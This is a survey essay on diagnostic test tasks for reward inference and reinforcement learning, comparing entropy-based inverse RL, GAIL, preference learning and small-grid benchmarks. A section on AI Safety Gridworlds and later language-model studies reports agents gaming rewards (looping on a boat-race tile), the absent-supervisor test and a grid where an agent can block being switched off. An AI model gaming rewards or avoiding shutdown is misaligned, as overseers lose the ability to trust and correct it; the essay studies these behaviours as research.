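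Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The obvious extension to a world with chance, multiplying by the probability of the chance events on the path, predicts behavior that no user could produce. For these three paths, the weights are e³ for the safe one, ½e⁴ for the lucky shortcut and practically zero for the unlucky one. The model therefore predicts a lucky shortcut 58% of the time and an unlucky one almost never, although anyone who takes the shortcut ends up in the trap half the time. Gleave and Toyer describe this mistake as a "log cost". The model treats the user as able to secure the lucky outcome by giving up log 2, or about 0.69, of return, in exchange for a gain of 1.

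Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart proposed later, corrects this. Entropy measures randomness, and both methods choose the most random model that still matches the demonstrations. Without discounting, the entropy of a path from a fixed start is a sum of two parts:

H(path) = Σ H(next state | state, action) + Σ H(action | state)

The first part is the randomness of the world and the second is the randomness of the user's choices. The original method maximises both, which biases it towards actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the first part "bonus entropy". The causal method maximises only the second part. It uses soft value iteration, which averages over an action's possible outcomes before comparing actions. The shortcut then has a value of roughly −198 and the safe path has a value of 3, so the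 predicted chance that a user takes the shortcut is practically zero. In experiments by Freire and colleagues, the original method did poorly on RiskyPath and the causal method did well.

One change turns the rug grid into a similar test. Suppose user B can no longer step onto the rug from the start but can try to jump over it in one move. Half of the jumps reach the exit, for a return of 9. The other half land on the rug and need one more move to reach the exit, for a return of 3. The average is 6, the same as for the detour, so under the causal model with β = 1 user B jumps half the time and lands on the rug in 25% of episodes. A learner that uses the causal model infers the correct value, w = −5. The original model with w = −5 predicts a landing on the rug in only 0.2% of episodes because, under that model, nearly every jump succeeds. A learner that uses the original model has to raise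 w to about 0 to match the observed 25%, and so mistakes user B for user A.

Nothing happens by chance in the ordinary rug grid, so the first sum is zero and both methods predict that user B prefers the direct route to the detour with probability 0.05. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two methods are equivalent in every deterministic environment with a fixed start, and Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) note the same equivalence in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A researcher who tests only deterministic grids could therefore miss the fault.

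A unit test also needs a right answer that people agree on. Ziebart and colleagues wanted each of the three routes in their diagram to have a probability of one third, although two of them overlap. Mai and colleagues use almost the same diagram to argue that if the two overlapping routes separate only for a very short stretch, they are hardly different, and a traveller should take each with a probability of about one quarter. Both entropy methods give one third, so they pass Ziebart's version of the test and fail Mai's. Only data on how people choose routes could settle which version is right.

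### Rewards that prolong or cut short an episode

Adding 2 to each of user B's rewards, as in an earlier example, produces an agent that never leaves the rug grid. Some methods build this fault into the rewards they learn. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that the classifier attributes to the expert. If D is the classifier's estimated probability that a move is the expert's, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Many programs also treat the reward as 0 after an episode ends. The agent then gains by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it under the second, whatever the expert did.

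*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns about 37% more than the expert. Such a bias can also make a poor method look good. Gleave and Toyer cite Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to make the robot seem competent, even with nothing learned from any expert.

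The EarlyTerm tasks adapt the three-state example. The agent can alternate between two states until the tenth step, or move to a third and end the episode. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy stays in the first task and leaves as soon as possible in the second. An agent with a built-in bias does well on one task and badly on the other, so both are necessary to distinguish bias from learning.

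Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, each by different developers. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A researcher comparing a new method with GAIL on tasks of variable length could therefore get very different results depending on which implementation they used.

The tasks also revealed a fault they were not designed to test. The comparison-based method, deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, did as well as the expert in some runs and no better than a random policy in others. The program compared only fragments of equal length, and in these tasks all such fragments have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore gave it no information about the reward, and it kept the random reward it started with. Knox and colleagues later addressed this problem by including fragments that continue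 past the end of an episode. A low score on EarlyTerm thus narrows down the cause, but finding it still requires inspecting the program.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the termination bias by learning a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of assuming that reward is 0. Gleave and Toyer recommend the simpler precaution of making all episodes the same length when comparing existing methods.

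### Noise, exploration and new starting points

NoisyObs is a deterministic 5×5 grid in which the agent starts in a corner and must reach the centre and stay there. It observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers, and a learner fails if it finds patterns in those numbers. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state, came close to the expert's score. One of the three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two.

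The preference learner gave a stranger result on a larger 7×7 grid, where its average score was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5. Freire and colleagues ran 24 seeds for 3 million steps each and varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500. Scores varied widely between runs with few random inputs, while runs with 500 varied less but never did very well. Freire and colleagues suspect that the noise helped the agent explore by keeping its behaviour varied. If so, NoisyObs measures exploration as well as resistance to noise, so it doesn't fully meet their criterion of isolation.

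Branching tests exploration. The agent makes ten decisions with two options each. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end, and only the complete correct path earns a reward. Learners that see demonstrations can copy the expert, and they tended to do well. The preference learner has to find the path itself before anyone can prefer it to another. An agent that always chose at random would succeed on average once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in 500,000 steps. But the preference learner trains its agent on the inferred reward from the start, and that reward may lead the agent away from the goal. Some runs failed as a result.

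InitShift, a tree with two levels of left-or-right choices, reverses the advantage. The expert starts at the root and always goes right twice, to a leaf worth 2. The learner starts one level down on the left, where going left leads to a leaf worth 1 and going right leads to a leaf worth −1. No demonstration reaches that part of the tree. Methods that learned a reward for each combination of state and action did worse than a random policy, because they learned a high reward for going right from an expert that always went right. Methods whose reward depended only on the state did about as well as a random policy. Only the preference learner succeeded, because it compared trajectories that began at the learner's own starting point.

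InitShift therefore tests something different from the EarlyTerm tasks, where a better program can remove the termination bias. In InitShift, no program can learn from the expert's demonstrations whether the left leaf is better than the right one, so a low score indicates a problem with the data. The equivalent in the rug grid would be demonstrations that never come near the rug.

In ProcGoal, the agent starts at a random position in a large grid, with a goal ten moves away. The default settings give 20,201 possible starting cells and 40 possible goals for each, or about 808,000 combinations. A run of 500,000 steps fits about 16,700 episodes, so the agent sees about 2% of the combinations at most. A learner that memorises cells will fail, but one that subtracts its own position from the goal's has only 40 starting situations to learn. Behavioural cloning reached the expert's score. Most other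 methods did reasonably well, but their scores varied a lot between seeds.

The suite also has three tasks that are not grids: following a curve (Parabola), comparing the sums of two halves of a long list (LargestSum) and sorting numbers (Sort). Behavioural cloning did about as badly as a random policy on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues suggest that it handles unfamiliar states less well than methods that learn a reward, and that ProcGoal was easier for it because the states there are discrete. On Sort, even an ordinary reinforcement learner given the true reward fell short of the expert in some runs, so a low score may have nothing to do with reward inference. This is a reason to include a method that is given the true reward.

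### Three repairs to the preference learner

Freire and colleagues then used the suite to improve the preference learner. They believed its comparisons were not varied enough. The trajectories being compared come from an agent that is still learning to maximise the inferred reward. Suppose the agent comes across an excellent state halfway through training. The reward network has not been trained on that state, so its prediction there is arbitrary and probably lower than for a fairly good state already in its training data. The agent learns to avoid the excellent state, which then rarely appears in the comparisons, so the prediction stays wrong.

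They tried three repairs:

- **Slower training of the agent**, so that its behaviour stays varied for longer. This raised the score on Branching, but only modestly.
- **Random moves 10% of the time** while the agent collects trajectories for comparison. This gave the most stable results. Scores on every task were similar to the original program's or much higher, with clear gains on Branching and LargestSum.
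- **A bonus for states and actions that are rare in the comparisons.** This also helped on Branching and LargestSum, but the program did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal. These tasks have so many states that the agent may have kept exploring instead of pursuing the goal.

All three repairs also improved the score on NoisyObs. An average over all the tasks would have hidden how the bonus worked by combining the gain on Branching with the loss on ProcGoal. The support for the original diagnosis is weaker, because Freire and colleagues developed and scored the repairs on the same tasks, and a repair can raise a score for reasons other than the one its designer intended.

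### Testing agents that receive a reward

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied the unit-test idea to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the true reward and does not have to infer it. Each experiment in their suite, bsuite, is meant to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast, with results in under 30 minutes on a standard processor. Scalability is the main criterion that *DERAIL* does not share. bsuite varies the size of a task to show at what size an agent starts to fail.

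In the suite's memory experiment, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to repeat it at step N. One agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information between steps, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that. The cause was easy to identify because the agent's training procedure looked back exactly 30 steps. Testing only one value of N, such as 20 or 40, would have suggested that the agent's memory either worked or didn't, without revealing the 30-step limit.

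The deep sea experiment resembles Branching. The agent descends an N×N grid one row at a time, moving left or right at each step. Each move right carries a small penalty, but only an agent that moves right every time earns the reward of 1. At N = 10 a random agent succeeds as rarely as in Branching, and at N = 50 it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only the one designed for efficient exploration performed well at the larger sizes.

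In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave some agents the wrong reward. Each of their grids is at most 10×10 and has an observed reward and a hidden performance function. They call a task a robustness problem if the two are the same and a specification problem if they differ. In the rug grid, a designer who forgot that user B dislikes the rug would create a specification problem. The agent would take the direct route and get an observed return of 8 but a hidden score of 3.

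In the absent supervisor grid, a short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent receives a punishment of 30 only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts 30 whether or not a supervisor is present. In the boat race grid, the agent earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden score counts progress round the track. An agent can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. The two reinforcement learners that Leike and colleagues trained learned to exploit both loopholes. They also got high rewards and low hidden scores in two other grids, one where a box can get stuck in a corner and one where a bucket over the agent's head makes dry tomato plants look watered.

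One objection is that these tests are unfair because nothing tells the agent what the designer really wants. Leike and colleagues reply that they withheld this information on purpose, to show how an agent behaves when its reward is wrong. They add that an agent can earn more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They suggest reward learning as a general remedy, but left its problems out of the suite because these were harder to express as grids. *DERAIL* later filled part of that gap.

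### Upkeep and use since 2025

Development of all three suites has largely stopped. The *DERAIL* tasks are now part of seals, a software package for testing methods that learn from user data, and its *Diagnostic Tasks* documentation page still lists all of them. Ecosyste.ms, a tracker of open-source software, recorded in June 2025 that the seals code was last updated in September 2023 and that the package was still labelled "early beta". It lists bsuite as last updated in April 2024 and now archived, which means that the code remains available but no longer accepts changes. Its *AI safety gridworlds* page lists that suite as archived too, almost four years after its last update.

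The main addition to seals is a set of "renovated" benchmarks, which are standard tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, with incidental clues to the reward removed. These clues include the moment an episode ends and the score on the screen. The benchmarks apply the lesson of the EarlyTerm tasks to larger environments, but most of the Atari games in the package still display the score.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted all nine safety grids to text and ran four language models from 2025 on them. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not mention the goal, the rewards or the dangers. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

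The absent supervisor grid is meant to catch agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. These models apparently did not, since Çağatan and Zhao report that the models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. Observed scores exceeded hidden ones by 13.5 to 17.1 points, which Çağatan and Zhao interpret as reward hacking. But an agent that always crossed the tile and ignored the supervisor would show a gap of 15, because the 30-point penalty applies to the hidden score in every episode and to the observed score in only half.

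A high score can mislead in the same way. In another grid, the agent may be switched off on its way to the goal and can press a button to prevent this. The hidden score is higher when the agent leaves the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, against an estimated maximum of about 40. Its written reasoning showed that it had walked onto the switch-off tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

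Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both measures and showed no comparable gap. After training in the boat race, the two largest scored about 22 on the observed reward and about 0 on the hidden one, because they had settled on one arrow tile. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking, since the gap appeared only after the models were trained to maximise the observed reward. In a grid with an island, most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided further penalties for each step, much as an agent with a bias towards early endings would in EarlyTerm−.

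*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses five of the grids to test whether a language model can work out the hidden objective from warnings. In each round, the model made three attempts at a grid, learned which steps had been dangerous but not why, and then wrote itself rules for the next round. In the box grid, pushing the box into a corner gives an observed score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a slightly longer route gives 43 on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually found the longer route with the warnings, but usually kept pushing the box into the corner when they could reflect only on the observed reward.

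Gallego also added five text scenarios with the same structure, including a database migration and a compliance review. The method eliminated the warnings in all of them by the second round. However, the warnings come from the hidden performance function, and the model receives them in the same environment where Gallego scores it. Leike and colleagues had asked that agents receive no feedback on their behaviour in the environment used for evaluation. Gallego's results therefore show that the models can learn a local rule from very little feedback, but not that they would recognise the same danger in a grid they had never seen.

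## How well small-grid results predict results on harder tasks

A researcher who tests every new method in a small grid and pursues only the successful ones is using the grid as a filter. This can lead to a false pass, where a method does well in the grid but fails on the harder task, or a false rejection, where a method does badly in the grid but would have worked on the harder task.

How well a grid result predicts performance on a harder task depends on how often good methods fail the grid test and bad ones pass it. Suppose that 20 of 100 new methods would work on the harder task, and that 90% of those pass the grid test, as do 30% of the rest. Then 18 good methods and 24 bad ones pass, so most methods that pass would fail on the harder task. Only 2 of the 58 that fail the grid test would have worked. With these invented rates, failing the grid test is much stronger evidence than passing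 it. Other rates could reverse this, and measuring the real ones requires running the same methods in both settings.

Researchers seldom test a method on harder tasks after it fails in a grid, so most false rejections go undetected. False passes are easier to find. For example, McKinney and colleagues found that longer training harmed retrained agents on HalfCheetah but not in a 10×10 grid.

### Rankings that held and rankings that changed

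Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested the same method in PICK UP, their 5×5 grid of liked and disliked objects, and on two writing tasks (summarising articles and turning notes into emails). In the writing tasks, GPT-4o simulated users with preferences such as using emojis or writing in screenplay style. The agent saw what each user wrote and had to infer their preferences. A language model then rated how clearly the agent's texts showed each true preference, on a scale from −2 to 2.

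The method, PREDICT, compares the user's result with the agent's own attempt, called a candidate, up to three times, using a new candidate after each revision of the preferences. It also splits compound preferences into single ones and drops any that the user's other examples don't support. The base version makes one comparison and doesn't split or check the preferences.

| Version | PICK UP (return) | Summaries (rating) | Emails (rating) |
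|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −0.07 | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| Base version | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| One inference, no candidate | 1.24 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| One inference, one candidate | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Full method without the check | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Full method | 1.40 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| In-context learning | not run | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Full method with in-context learning | not run | 1.32 | 1.64 |
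| True preferences | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.84 |

The full method scores higher than the base version by 8 points in the grid, 13 in the summary task and 7 in the email task, on a scale where 0 is an agent that knows no preferences and 100 is one that knows the true ones. A researcher who had used the grid to choose between the two versions would have chosen correctly for both writing tasks.

The grid was a poorer guide to which parts of the method helped. Adding a candidate for comparison changed the grid score from 1.24 to 1.18, so a researcher might have dropped the comparison as useless. The same change raised the score from 0.25 to 0.49 in summaries and lowered it from 1.02 to 0.95 in emails. The grid scores had standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.20 across only five seeds, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance, as could the difference in emails. Only the gain in summaries clearly exceeds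 the noise. The grid result was therefore inconclusive, and dropping the comparison because of it would have been as much a statistical mistake as a fault of the grid.

The tasks also differ in what the learner sees, which could explain the result. In PICK UP, the learner reads a list of all the objects, including those the user left behind. A summary comes with no list of what the user could have written but didn't, and a candidate partly makes up for the missing list.

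PICK UP could not test the splitting of compound preferences because its format allows only single likes and dislikes. In the writing tasks, splitting barely changed the average scores but reduced how much they varied between seeds. The standard deviation fell from 0.13 to 0.06 in summaries and from 0.28 to 0.10 in emails.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did not run in-context learning in the PICK UP grid. This method shows the language model the user's earlier texts. It beat PREDICT on summaries and matched it on emails. It did best when a preference concerned form, such as the layout of a screenplay, which is easier to imitate than to describe. PREDICT did better on preferences about tone. Every preference in PICK UP fits into a phrase like "likes yellow", so a method that can learn preferences that are hard to describe has no advantage there.

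The grid tests included another method that learns directly from examples, behavioural cloning. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues first trained a network to copy 1,000 trajectories from other users, then adjusted it to the current user's few examples. Its return was −0.01, hardly better than that of an agent that knew no preferences. Learning directly from a handful of examples later beat PREDICT on summaries. Rejecting that approach based on the grid result would have been a mistake, because GPT-4o knows a great deal about writing before it sees any examples, while the small network knew only the grid.

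When results on a grid and a harder task disagree, the harder task's score may be flawed. An earlier version of the writing benchmark used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked a language model for two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence. The first haiku was 17 edits from the second but 16 from the sentence, so by this score the sentence was the closer match. They then gave agents different subsets of the true preferences and measured the correlation between each subset's closeness to the full set and the agent's score. It was 0.76 for the language model's ratings and 0.12 for edit distance. PICK UP avoids this problem because its designers can calculate the return exactly.

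### When to ask the user

The order of the weaker methods also changed in experiments by Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*. Their robots can interrupt a task to ask the user which of two actions is better. A robot assigns a probability to each possible reward and calculates how much an answer would improve its next decision:

value of a question = average over answers of [max over actions a of E(Q(s, a) | answer)] − max over actions a of E(Q(s, a))

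Here E averages over the possible rewards. The robot asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a robot in the rug grid is equally likely to be serving user A or user B. Without asking, it does best to take the detour, which returns 6. If the robot asks whether to go up or right at the start, and the user answers by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the robot can follow the answer and expect a return of 6.81, which is 0.81 more than without asking.

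The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum before the inner average, and the rug grid shows that this is a mistake. Taking each user's best return first and then averaging gives (8 + 6)/2 = 7 before the question and, on average, 7 after it, so no question would ever be worth asking. The paper's description in words has the correct order, and the program presumably did too, since the robots in the experiments asked questions.

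Myers and colleagues compared this method with asking at random and with asking when the robot was uncertain, meaning that the value of its currently preferred action varied a lot between the possible rewards. In the rug grid, a robot that asks only when uncertain would never ask. It prefers going up, which is worth 6 for both users, so it detects no uncertainty, even though asking could gain 2 for user A.

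The uncertainty rule failed in the experiments too. Myers and colleagues used three grid layouts with walls, lava and a hidden goal in a random empty cell, and computed the best policy for every possible goal by value iteration. For a given number of questions, the new method generally scored highest, and the uncertainty rule did much worse than asking at random.

Myers and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent can reach nearly any goal in these grids, so the returns are similar wherever the goal is. The spread of values then has little to do with where the agent must choose a direction. A robot that asks at random will sometimes ask in such a place. The uncertainty rule is deterministic, so a robot following it can get stuck in a state where it needs to ask but never does.

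They then tested the methods on a simulated motorway with 22 people, who each answered questions over five drives with each method. The participants rated statements about the car from 1 to 7.

| Measure | New method | Uncertainty rule | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Adapted to my preferences | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
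| Drove as I wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The new method came first on every measure, as the grid results had suggested, but among the ratings, its lead over the uncertainty rule was statistically significant only for asking at important points. As on the grids, the uncertainty rule timed its questions badly in the driving task, where most of them repeated the previous question. Yet participants rated it above random questioning on everything except timing, because it offered better options and, in their view, drove better. A researcher who dropped the uncertainty rule after the grid test would have missed these higher ratings, although the measured speeds supported the grid's ranking.

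The new method also performed best in a simulation where a robot arm pushed a block to a hidden goal. Myers and colleagues then ran it on a real arm, but only from starting positions where it had succeeded in simulation. This shows that the movements transfer to a real robot, but not how often the method would fail on one.

The grid results did not help in choosing the threshold for asking questions on harder tasks. The same threshold, just below 0.0012, led to 5 to 10 questions and a score above 0.5 in all three grid layouts. But Myers and colleagues used 0.05 in the driving experiments and 0.03 in the block-pushing experiments, about 42 and 25 times as much. The threshold is in units of return, so a researcher has to reset it whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

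### How accurate a reward has to be

A method can pass a test in a small grid and also work on a harder task, but need far more data there. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on the 14×14 grids that Shah and colleagues used in 2019 and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. The method collects behaviour from many tasks with known rewards and trains a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without modelling how users choose. The demonstrations don't have to be good, but new users must behave in the same ways as those in the training data.

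Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of users A and B, who each choose one route by the Boltzmann rule. The ideal network would predict w = −4.4 after a detour and w = −0.3 after a direct route. Neither user has either of these weights, but because a route's return changes linearly with w, the route that is best for the average weight also has the highest expected return.

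On the grid benchmark, Schwarzer and colleagues' method came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of simulated user and had the highest average of the five methods. For every user, it also did at least as well as the learner that Shah and colleagues had trained on known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues think their method had an advantage because, unlike that learner, it didn't first have to learn a model of how the user plans. They also note that the older approach has not been extended beyond tabular problems, so there are no results on harder tasks to compare with its good grid scores.

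In Meta-World, the reach task requires a robot arm to move to a point, while pick-place requires it to grasp an object and carry it to a point. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the initial distance that remains, averaged over time. In one experiment, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. In another, it only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object.

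| Task and demonstrations | Trained on inferred reward | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, circling the wrong point | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick-place, circling the wrong point | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pick-place, gestures only | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less in all of these conditions, as expected when the demonstrator does not perform the task. The method that passed in the grid also worked on the robot tasks, but the two experiments tested different programs. In the grid, the network received the user's complete policy and predicted the reward of every cell at once. In Meta-World, it received a set of trajectories and predicted the reward of one state at a time. The rival methods also differed between the two settings, so the results can't show whether the ranking of methods in the grid predicts their ranking on the robot tasks.

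The robot tasks also needed very different amounts of data. The scores in the table come from 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 in reach and 0.02 in pick-place.

Pick-place needs a much more accurate learned reward because its true reward combines small, gradually increasing rewards, which guide the arm to the object and into a grasp, with a large bonus when the object reaches the goal. A network trained to minimise squared error reduces its error most by predicting the bonus correctly, so it predicts the small rewards poorly. A robot that learns from these predictions often fails to grasp the object. In the rug grid, by contrast, choosing the wrong route reduces user B's return by 3, but the agent still reaches the exit.

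The learned reward could also be too high in states that the labelled data didn't cover, as with the reward networks of McKinney and colleagues. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced these problems by including more and more examples of carried objects as training went on. In the grid benchmark, by contrast, the training data gave the reward of every cell.

A further experiment supports the view that the reward was the weak point. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to predict the goal's position instead of a reward, and a ready-made controller moved the arm there. With only 80 training tasks, this version scored 0.76 in pick-place, so even the circling demonstrations contained enough information about the goal. However, it had a large advantage because the controller already knew how to grasp. Another version predicted the correct action in each state and scored 0.70 with 80 tasks and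 100 labelled states each. Small errors in a predicted action usually cause small errors in behaviour, while a small error in a reward can change which behaviour is best.

### What makes a task hard

Researchers could choose better test grids if they knew which properties make both small grids and large tasks hard. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) examines whether the usual measures of difficulty for tabular problems predict how well neural networks learn. Its experiments concern ordinary reinforcement learning, not reward inference.

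They used three measures:

- **Diameter:** the number of moves it takes on average, by the best policy, to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. A large diameter makes a problem hard to explore.
- **Suboptimality gaps:** the optimal advantages of the actions with the sign reversed. Small gaps make the best action hard to identify, so the measure adds up their reciprocals.
- **Effective horizon:** roughly, how many moves ahead an agent must search before random play from there reveals the best action.

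Conserva and colleagues built Pharos, a software package that can calculate such measures for environments with millions of states. They created many variants of four environments. Two were grids with fewer than 100 states, one of them a frozen lake with penalties in some cells. The other two were versions of the arcade games Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table, twice on each variant. In one run the input was an image, and in the other it was a vector, a list of numbers that fully describes the state.

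They then fitted linear models that predicted the agent's total regret during training from the three hardness measures. A single model for all the environments and both kinds of input explained 9% of the variance. A model for vector inputs alone explained 60%, and one for image inputs alone explained 30%. These models also included terms for the type of environment, so the hardness measures themselves may explain even less.

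One reason for the poor fit is that tabular measures ignore what the agent observes. The rug grid has the same diameter and gaps whether a learner receives the coordinates of its cell or a photograph of the room. Conserva and colleagues could not correct for this by treating images as harder, because the DQN learned the plain grids better from vectors but learned Freeway and Breakout better from images. They suggest that the vectors for the two games, which have to list many objects, resemble tables of data, and that neural networks handle such tables poorly.

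Separate models for each environment explained more of the variance (96% for the frozen lake, 92% for Breakout, 67% for Freeway and 42% for the plain grids), but the factors that predicted difficulty differed between environments. All three tabular measures predicted difficulty in the frozen lake and the type of input did not, whereas only the type of input did in Freeway. A researcher who chose test grids based on the frozen lake results would therefore have ignored the only factor that mattered in Freeway.

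Conserva and colleagues also compared the DQN with tabular Q-learning, which estimates the same values in a table. The tabular learner did much better in the small environments, where the DQN never found the best policy for the frozen lake from images. The DQN did better in the large environments, where the tabular learner did not solve Breakout in the time allowed. Someone choosing between the two based on a small grid would have wrongly accepted the tabular learner and rejected the DQN for the large environments.

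The reason is that an agent that uses a table learns about each state separately. In a small environment, it can visit every state often enough for this not to matter, but with millions of states it has to apply what it has learned to states it has never seen. The same reasoning applies to a reward-inference method that estimates a separate reward for every cell, although this experiment did not include one. The main limitation is that most of the results come from a single deep learning method, although a second method, PPO, produced similar results (the two methods' performance had a correlation of 0.81).

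### Learning rules discovered in small tasks

Other research uses small tasks to discover a learning rule, then applies that rule to much harder tasks. This work also concerns reinforcement learning in general rather than reward inference, but it includes some of the largest comparisons between grids and harder tasks.

A learning rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. People usually design these rules by hand, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a network to act as the rule, adjusting it so that the agents it trained got more reward. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), takes as input the agent's rewards and the probabilities of its chosen actions, but not the agent's observations or the available actions. The same rule can therefore train an agent in a grid or on an Atari game.

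Oh and colleagues developed LPG only on toy tasks. They used ten kinds of grid, from 5×7 to 13×13 cells, and five kinds of chain, in which the first action determines a reward that arrives at the end. LPG did better than A2C, a standard hand-designed rule, on most of these tasks. On Atari, LPG produced agents that beat human players at 14 games, but A2C was better overall. Choosing between the rules by their toy-task scores would have meant picking the worse one for most Atari games. The toy-task comparison also favoured LPG because it had adapted to those tasks.

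Results on grids that LPG had not trained on were better predictors of results on harder tasks. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LPG with GROOVE, a version that chooses its own training grids. The two scored about the same on the half of the unseen grids where each rule did best, but GROOVE was consistently better on the other half. LPG also fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many grids as GROOVE did. On Atari, GROOVE did better than LPG on 39 games and worse on 17, with one tie. The ranking on unseen grids carried over to Atari, but a test that used only easy grids would have shown little difference between the two.

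The choice of training grids mattered more than their number. Jackson and colleagues found that a rule developed on five grids designed to pose typical problems, such as delayed or uncertain rewards, did better on simplified Atari games than one developed on 64 random grids. Oh and colleagues had also found that adding the chains to the training tasks greatly improved results on Atari.

GROOVE selects grids where agents trained by its rule earn much less than agents trained by A2C. Since the grids are solvable, Jackson and colleagues could also select them by exact regret, but to their surprise this produced rules that did significantly worse on all four of the simplified Atari games they tested. They suspect that exact regret favors artificially difficult grids because it ignores how long an agent would need to learn the best policy. A2C can do well only where learning is feasible, so a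 shortfall against it suggests that the rule could improve there. A comparison of reference agents supported this explanation, since A2C and PPO both worked better than an expert policy.

The question of whether success on small artificial tasks carries over to harder ones also arises in recent work beyond grids. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (2025) learned its reinforcement-learning rule, Disco103, on 103 games and other tasks designed by people. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DiscoRL's procedure but replaced the human-designed games with 16 small games generated by random neural networks. Each game had a state of 32 numbers, four actions and 128 steps per episode.

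On four small generated games that Gaspard's rule had not trained on, agents that learned by the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The rule did less well on six human-designed tasks, which included landing a spacecraft and four Atari games. It beat its untrained starting version on all six, but closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between that version and DQN.

Gaspard's rule scored higher than Disco103 on 9 of the 16 generated games, but Disco103 scored higher on 5 of the 6 human-designed tasks. Gaspard had trained the rule on the generated games, and each comparison on those games used only two agents per rule. Disco103 had received far more training, so Gaspard can't tell whether the rule's weaker results on the human-designed tasks come from too little variety in the generated games, too little training, or both.

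## Faults that small grids cannot show

A small grid can reveal a fault only if its design lets the fault affect the results. The mistake that RiskyPath exposes had no visible effect in deterministic grids, and errors in a learner's choice rule went unnoticed when the simulated user followed the same rule. Adding a move with a random outcome revealed the first fault, and changing the simulated user revealed the second. Replacing coordinates with images is about as easy as either change. Other assumptions are harder to remove. The designers of most small grids assume that they have listed everything the user cares about, that a program can answer for a person, that an agent will find few errors to exploit in a learned reward, and that the agent knows nothing about the program that scores it.

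### Preferences outside the designer's list

The rug example builds in the assumption that the user's only unknown preference concerns the rug. Suppose a new user, C, doesn't mind the rug but has a cat that sleeps on it, and disturbing the cat subtracts 5 from C's return. The direct route returns 3 and the detour 6, as for user B, so the learner infers w = −5 and chooses the best route for C. Walling off the centre doesn't reveal that the learner has wrongly attributed the penalty to the rug, because C still behaves like B.

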